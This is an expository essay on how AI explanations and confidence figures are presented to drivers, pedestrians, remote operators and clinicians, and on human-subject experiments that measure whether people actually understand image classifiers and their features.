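Drivers' preferences are a poor guide to what a safety driver should be shown, because more detail has drawbacks. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) found that trust was highest when the car explained what the detected objects meant for its behaviour, but these explanations also took more mental effort. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang describes a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred more information, though it may have slowed their response to hazards.

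Detailed explanations can also reveal mistakes, and *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) reports that passengers became more anxious when this happened. A passenger who cannot intervene gains little from learning that the car has mistaken a van for a bus, but a safety driver should know, because the same network may soon make a more serious mistake.

### What should "80% pedestrian" mean?

A percentage shown next to a detected object has a testable meaning. If a network is calibrated, about 80% of the objects it labels "80% pedestrian" really are pedestrians. Checking this requires a set of detections that people have verified.

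| Displayed figure | Detections | Actual pedestrians | Actual share | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 124 | 62% | 2 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of detections, which here is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.9 percentage points. With 300 detections, chance typically shifts the actual share by about two points, so the gap of five in the middle row is probably real. The last row is the most worrying because a driver is least likely to double-check a figure of 95%.

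Engineers can often correct such overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the network's scores by one number *T* before converting them into percentages. If "pedestrian" scores two points more than the only other label, the network displays 88%. With *T* = 2, the difference shrinks to one point and the display changes to 73%, but the most likely label stays the same.

Calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful. If 30% of detected objects are pedestrians, a network that displays "30% pedestrian" for each object is perfectly calibrated, but the driver can't use the figure to distinguish pedestrians from other objects. A calibration check also leaves out pedestrians the network fails to detect, because they have no figure.

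On unfamiliar scenes, the percentages can fail completely. The usual conversion, called softmax, depends only on the differences between scores:

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*)

Scores of 9, 7 and 5 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" give 87% for "pedestrian". Scores of −5, −7 and −9 also give 87%, although the object may resemble none of the three. Even if the object is a horse, the percentages for these three classes must add up to 100. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because engineers choose the temperature using familiar scenes. Showing the disagreement among several separately trained networks helps in some cases, but they may all make the same mistake.

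### Showing doubt to a driver

*Automation Transparency*, a driving simulator study by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, suggests what a good sign of uncertainty could achieve. In the study, 34 people rode along a motorway in changing fog while doing a search task on a tablet. One group also saw a stylised heartbeat, which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The car eventually asked everyone to take over, seven seconds before a collision.

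The group with the heartbeat adjusted their trust better to the conditions and took over more safely, but they also reported a higher workload and did worse at the search task. In his doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) found that a display designed for peripheral awareness required fewer glances and less effort than the earlier visual one.

The heartbeat followed the fog exactly because the researchers controlled both. A real network's uncertainty may be high in clear weather or low in fog, so these results show the benefit of a nearly ideal uncertainty signal.

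Earlier studies seem to conflict on whether displaying uncertainty raises or lowers trust. Colley and colleagues describe one in which a simple face-like symbol raised trust, and another in which bars lowered it although drivers took control sooner. Either result can be good, because trust should rise if people underestimate the system and fall if they overestimate it. A study therefore has to compare trust with the system's actual reliability.

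### People outside the car

A remote operator sees the street only through the car's sensors, often with a delay. Sending a segmented picture, in which each type of object has a single colour, can reduce the delay because it takes less data than full video. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* describes two user studies of how well people recognise hazards in such pictures. But if the network misses a cyclist, the operator won't see the cyclist either and has no way to discover the mistake. Even a poor video of the relevant area would be a useful check.

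Pedestrians can see the street, but not what a car will do. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a car should show pedestrians how confident it is. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a dark street in front of a driverless car. The car always stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road, but participants didn't know beforehand that it would stop. In two conditions, a screen on the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car signalled uncertainty by slowing down, speeding up and slowing down again, more abruptly when its confidence was low.

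People felt safer and trusted the car more with the text than with the uneven braking, and more with high confidence than with low. But the cars with text also braked smoothly, which may explain part of the difference. Every condition included some sign of confidence, so the study can't show that a percentage is better than no sign at all.

Four participants thought the percentage was the battery level. Those who understood it still had to decide how to act on it. One would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another felt unsafe even at 95%. A figure of 20% also conflicts with a green crossing, and the text does not make clear whether the car is unsure about the pedestrian's presence or about stopping. One participant reasonably said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross." If the car is unsure about a pedestrian, it should slow down early and steadily, which she can see without reading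 anything.

### What clinicians see

A radiologist can examine the original image, so a mark on it directs her to something she can check. Many approved products show less. US regulators define one class of software that notifies clinicians of urgent scans without marking a location in the original image. The radiologist learns that the software has flagged the scan and has to find the reason herself.

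Detection software marks the locations of findings, often with a score. The network has usually learned to make these marks from images marked by experts. A mark shows where the network places a finding, but not how it reached its conclusion. LumineticsCore, a US-authorised product that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, gives a simpler result. It advises staff either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year. This suits a general clinic, where staff may be unable to interpret the photograph, let alone a heatmap.

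Elangovan and Ting note that explainability varies substantially among products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that clinicians often find that elaborate explanations don't match how they reason. They also cite a survey in which 84% of users had encountered conflicting explanations for the same prediction. Two products could agree on a diagnosis but highlight different parts of the lung because their makers chose different heatmap methods. Since heatmaps locate findings on X-rays much less accurately than radiologists do, an outline from a network trained to draw outlines is usually a better way to show where a finding is.

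Clinicians also tend to follow the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. One remedy is to withhold the software's result until the radiologist has recorded her own, though this makes the reading slower.

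A probability needs checking at each hospital because it depends on how common the disease is there. In the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate was 34% at Mount Sinai and 1% at the NIH. Suppose a score of "80% pneumonia" is calibrated at Mount Sinai. The odds of pneumonia there are about 0.52 to 1 before anyone looks at the image and 4 to 1 afterward, so the image multiplies the odds by about 7.8. At the NIH, the odds start at about 0.01 to 1, and the same multiplication brings them to only 0.08 to 1, a probability of 7%. This assumes that the hospitals differ only in how common pneumonia is, not in how healthy or sick lungs look on an X-ray.

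### What the law asks for

Laws can require a machine to show its status, such as whether it is switched on or needs help, or to explain a result. Most current duties for vehicles concern status. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. The car must show whether the system is active, whether it has failed and when the driver must take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The regulation does not require a display of detected objects.

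The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to explain. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical imaging products, to make them transparent enough for users such as hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article requires a causal account of every result, so a hospital could probably meet these duties with good instructions, a marked image and tested probabilities.

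EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as certain systems for recruitment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. This right covers most of the listed uses, but not a medical device that counts as high-risk only because of product law. Cars are largely outside the Act, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

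Manufacturers must also give explanations to the authorities. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems, whose text an expert group approved in January 2026, requires manufacturers to present a safety case and to monitor their cars in service.

The duties that matter to accident investigators concern records. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to store when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. New cars in the EU must also have an event data recorder, which stores values such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a crash. In Tempe, such records would have shown that the software was driving and hardly braked, but not that it kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, which investigators learned from Uber's own data.

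A rule requiring cars to store classifications would help only where the software uses named classes. Keeping the sensor data from before the crash and the exact version of the software would be safer. Engineers could then rerun the network and test which parts of the scene affected its output, including parts that nobody had thought to record.

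## How can we tell whether a person has understood?

Ratings of trust and awareness show whether people like a dashboard display, but someone can feel well informed by a display or heatmap and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Prediction is a stronger test. An engineer who understands why the network labelled two photographs "cyclist" should be able to tell what it will do with a third. If she understands a single feature, she should be able to point to the part of a new photograph where it will be active. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the gain in correct predictions:

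utility = *P*(correct | with explanation) − *P*(correct | without explanation)

If people predict the network's output 60% of the time from photographs alone and 75% of the time after also studying heatmaps, the utility is 0.15. We subtract the 60% because many outputs are easy to guess. Anyone can predict that a good network will label a clear photograph of a bicycle "bicycle". A useful test therefore needs photographs that the network gets wrong, or a task in which the participants don't know the right answer.

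### Believing wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 people recruited online. Two were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that scores small regions separately and adds up the scores. The other two came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, networks that compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training images treated as typical of a class. Most of the photographs showed birds. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

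In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The table gives the results for birds.

| Explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one has been told. But the study can't show that explanations made people more credulous, because no group judged the predictions without them. With the names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge by. People may simply tend to say yes. The last column is more informative because that tendency raises both of the other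 figures. By this measure, Grad-CAM and ProtoTree hardly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the main task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its explanation, and had to find the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's own answer was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When the researchers asked which answer the network had chosen, participants identified it in 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong. So the heatmaps conveyed something about the network's preference, but people could not tell from them that the preference was mistaken.

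Participants also rated their own understanding. The average rating was 3.8 after the task (4 means "good") and fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

*HIVE* may have tested prototype explanations unfairly. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid how strongly each prototype matched and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks decide. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, and participants worked through only the last two. If people can use an explanation only after researchers have removed most of it, it is not very intelligible, so the simplified test may even make the method look better than it is.

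Explanations can expose errors if people can check them. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about documents and draws a box around the text that contains the answer. Participants reliably distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and could often find the right answer from the marked regions alone. They could read the text in the box, whereas a person who knows little about birds can't tell whether a highlighted wing belongs to a given species.

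### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) taught people to predict an image classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. These had no heatmaps, so participants couldn't read the answers off the explanation. One group never saw heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps of whatever was visually conspicuous in each photograph, which contained no information about the classifier, to control for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people look more carefully.

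In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people without training can't tell apart. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the networks were wrong on half of the examples, so knowing the animals did not help. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

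| Heatmap shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Uninformative map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies, where the shortcut lay outside the animal and a heatmap over the snow revealed it. Plain gradients helped most with the leaves, although they were among the least useful methods for the huskies. No method helped with the foxes. Of the six methods tested, only SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant improvement in two tasks.

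The heatmaps probably failed with foxes because highlighting the ears of both species doesn't show which property of the ears matters. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. With only three datasets, though, other differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern.

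They also found that deletion tests, the standard automatic measure of faithfulness, did not predict which heatmaps would help people. Some of the least useful methods scored among the best on these tests. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) likewise found that automatic measures did not reflect what helped people. Faithfulness may still matter, because deletion tests measure it poorly and the heatmaps also differed in how cluttered they looked.

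### How correct does an explanation have to be?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by simulating the classifier. It sorted line charts into two classes by the shape of one stretch of the line. Since the researchers knew which stretch determined the class, they could highlight a stretch that overlapped with it by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of 200 people saw highlighting at one of these levels. They practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more, with the highlighting still visible.

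Participants were less accurate at 70% overlap than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The evidence for a difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so small improvements in faithfulness may make little difference to people. Less correct highlighting mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance.

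Some people predicted the classifier's outputs well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Correct prediction is therefore good evidence of understanding but not proof. For example, an engineer might believe that a network recognises cyclists by their helmets when it actually uses the wheels. Her predictions will be right when helmets and wheels appear together, but wrong for a parked bicycle, which has wheels but no helmet.

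People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the heatmap's highlighting was fully correct. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how correct a heatmap is, so a driver or doctor can't rely on feeling that they have understood it.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. It can occur even when the machine gives no explanation, as it did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed system credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists therefore had some reason to trust the system by the time the wrong suggestions began.

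Explanations are supposed to help people notice such errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was 49.8% before they saw it and 48.8% after. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying every answer. They relied on the AI too little overall, and the explanations did not help them see when to accept its answers.

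*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Their accuracy on those questions did not fall significantly, so many would have been wrong anyway. Even so, they caught few of the mistakes that a human check is meant to catch.

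Explanations help in some cases. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy is the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A system like this might be worth using, but the average gain doesn't show that about a quarter of the doctors did worse.

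Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how the explanations affect their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear. Several studies linked example images and named concepts to improvements in both. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence fragile. It is also scarce, as they rejected 90 other papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

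### A shortcut in the two-choice test

These experiments concern a network's answers. To find out whether people understand its units, researchers have mostly used a test by Borowski and colleagues, in which participants choose which of two photographs activates a unit more. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to compare nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units.

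People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the examples were natural photographs. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, which was then almost ten years old, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did for every network.

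Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs were among the most and least activating in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise a unit's extreme cases but not to predict its response to more ordinary photographs.

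In May 2026, Colin and colleagues showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can also pass this test without knowing what the unit responds to. A participant who sees corn in all the weakly activating examples and in one of the two test photographs can choose the other photograph, knowing only that the unit does not respond to corn.

To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. If the test measured only understanding, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% for the CNN ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 people, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance. The shortcut is evidently more useful for ResNet-50 than for the transformer.

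Correcting for the baselines can reverse the ranking. The 2023 study had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer gained about 26 or 27 points over its own baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. However, the result depends on the method of correction, because ResNet-50 also had less room to improve. As a share of the possible gain, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46 for the transformer, the two improvements are nearly the same. The original three-point lead therefore means little, but the control doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to understand.

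### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people cannot answer by elimination. They tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. To make the features comparable across networks, they used the same 559 photographs for each network and selected the three features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph.

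Participants in the localizability task studied a feature's synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps, then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers scored each click against a RISE heatmap of the feature in the new photograph. A simple percentile would be hard to compare between features, because some are active over half the picture and others in one small spot. They therefore fixed the average activation at a score of 0.5. If *p* is the percentile of the clicked point and *m* the percentile of the average activation, the score is

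*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *m*, if *p* < *m*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), otherwise

Suppose the average lies at the 70th percentile, so 70% of the picture is below average. A click at the 85th percentile is halfway between the average's rank and the maximum rank, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.75 − *m*/2, or 0.40 in this example, because they are spread evenly over the percentiles. A participant who always clicked on the main object might well score above 0.5 without understanding anything. A control group that saw only the new photographs would have shown how large this advantage is.

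There is no ground truth for what a feature means, so the researchers scored descriptions indirectly, in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and the active parts of the nine photographs. A description of a different feature would score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

### Which networks people understood

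The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. It compares two vision transformers trained on labelled images, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models about the size of ViT-B. Localizability scores are multiplied by 100.

| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
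| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on the first three measures. The absolute differences in plausibility are small, but measured from 0.19, ViT-B's score is about a third higher than SigLIP's. The ranking could have reflected a bias in CLIP, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last.

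People were most confident about DINOv2, and researchers have often treated its features as a good example of interpretability. But it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. An engineer who chose a network because its features seemed clear might therefore choose one of the hardest to understand.

The best predictor of localizability was how local a network's features are, meaning how far their activity is confined to a small part of the picture. The researchers measured this with a formula by Hoyer:

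*H* = (√*n* − *L*₁/*L*₂) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels in the heatmap, *L*₁ is the sum of their values, and *L*₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, *H* is 1 for a heatmap of (1, 0, 0, 0), about 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0), and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1). Across the six networks, the rank correlation between locality and localizability was 0.91.

People understandably find it easier to learn about a feature that marks one ear than one that covers half a meadow. The scoring does not create this result, since it is stricter with local features. Their few very active pixels raise the average to a high percentile, and a click must land in an even higher one to score well. But locality is calculated from the same kind of heatmap that participants saw, so the finding may partly mean that compact heatmaps are easier to read. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes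 local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2.

A second predictor was whether a network groups things broadly as people do, for example judging a buffalo to be more like a spider than like grass. Its correlation with localizability was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on another, where it was not significant. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, made no noticeable difference.

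### How far to trust the ranking

The localizability scores depend on RISE, one of the masking methods whose faithfulness is uncertain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another masking method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first, with 73.8 against 72.4 for DINOv3 and 72.2 for CLIP, but its lead shrank from more than six points to less than two. ViT-S fell below both of those foundation models. The researchers say that the broad order stays the same, which is true of the top and bottom, but ViT-B's lead over the best foundation models is too small to support a strong conclusion.

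The sparse autoencoders are another complication, because participants never tested the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reproduce. The autoencoders captured about 72% of the variation in ViT-B, but 80% in DINOv2 and 90% in SigLIP. If the remainder is harder to understand, leaving more of it out makes ViT-B look more understandable relative to the others. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between the share captured and localizability is −0.77. Colin and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly the same share captured but differ by almost six points. It could still explain part of the gap.

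The choice of features may also favour the supervised networks. All the features come from the last layer or the one before it, and the researchers picked those most important for sorting ImageNet photographs into labelled categories, the kind of task the supervised networks had trained for. DINOv2 also represents depth and outlines, and people might do better or worse on the features it uses for those.

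Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark, and conclude that the gap does not result from greater ability. Six networks are too few to support this conclusion, since a correlation among six has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. All six correlations with classification and segmentation were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which is consistent with a substantial trade-off. DINOv3 is a reason to hope that there is none, as it is among the most capable of the six networks and scored well on interpretability for a foundation model, but it is only one case.

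### Measuring models instead of adding methods

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that the field should change direction. Researchers have spent more than a decade inventing and comparing heatmaps, feature visualisations, concepts and circuits, but have hardly asked how interpretable the networks themselves are, or whether newer ones are easier to understand. Colin and colleagues think the existing tools are good enough to compare what networks represent. They also want to test whether independent evaluators can understand a network, because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

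They insist that researchers must measure understanding and not infer it from something else. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, instead compared three types of network by how closely their heatmaps matched recordings of where people looked. This shows whether a network uses the same parts of a picture as people do, but a person may be unable to tell what the network does with them. In the six-network comparison, a similar measure of overlap correlated at only 0.14 with localizability.

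There is a strong case for measuring networks, because a hospital or carmaker chooses a network and not just a way of drawing heatmaps. But measuring a network's interpretability requires a method of explaining it. Elangovan and Ting likewise found that the stability of heatmaps depended on the network and method together, and ViT-B's lead also changed under HSIC. A ranking of networks should therefore use at least two methods, and a hospital should not choose a network based on a ranking that changes with the method.

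*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing after-the-fact explanations with protocols in which experts verify a system's outputs, while keeping a place for technical analysis of the model itself. But verification, like crash statistics, can't show why a system fails.

### Can a program take the test?

Testing people on each of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000, by the 2023 study's estimate. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) instead gives the two-choice test to a program, which uses a model of how similar two images look to people. Suppose one test photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating examples and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has 0.4 to both. The program picks the first because its difference is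 0.3 and the other's is zero. A larger gap between these differences counts as a more confident choice.

The program's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's scores across networks and 0.80 across single units. The second figure is close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human scores allows. The researchers also tested 236 people on the units that the program rated easiest and hardest in two networks. As predicted, people did better than usual on the units rated easiest and worse on those rated hardest.

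Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. InceptionV1 scored as the most interpretable, and networks that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units. These 835 networks provide better evidence about a possible trade-off than six can, although the scores are for single units, not features.

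However, the program automates a flawed test. Like a person taking the test, it compares each photograph with the weakly activating examples, so it can succeed by detecting corn. Its close match with human scores doesn't fix the flaw, because the human scores reflect the same shortcut.

Other automatic scores have a similar gap. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear and how polysemantic a unit's example images are, and compares these scores with people's judgements. A second AI model can also score a feature's label, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a newer version of this procedure for language models costs about 150 times less than the original. This kind of scoring shows whether an AI model can use a label, but a person may still misunderstand it.

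Human tests also cost less than the largest estimates. One of the *HIVE* studies of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 people, and the test with huskies and foxes cost about $50 per method and task. Estimating a network's average score doesn't require testing every unit. In a pilot study on 80 units of DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found that random samples of 30 typically gave an average within about 1.4 percentage points of the full result. A program is most useful for finding particular units among millions, such as those that people are likely to misread.

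Zimmermann and colleagues hope that engineers will eventually train networks to score well on automatic tests. This could make networks easier to understand, but training could also raise the score by making the photographs that activate each unit most strongly look alike, while the unit still responds to unrelated things at lower activations. The automatic test would miss this because it uses only photographs that produce extreme activations. Researchers would have to catch it by testing people on photographs that activate the units moderately, for which people's accuracy was already sharply lower in 2023 tests.
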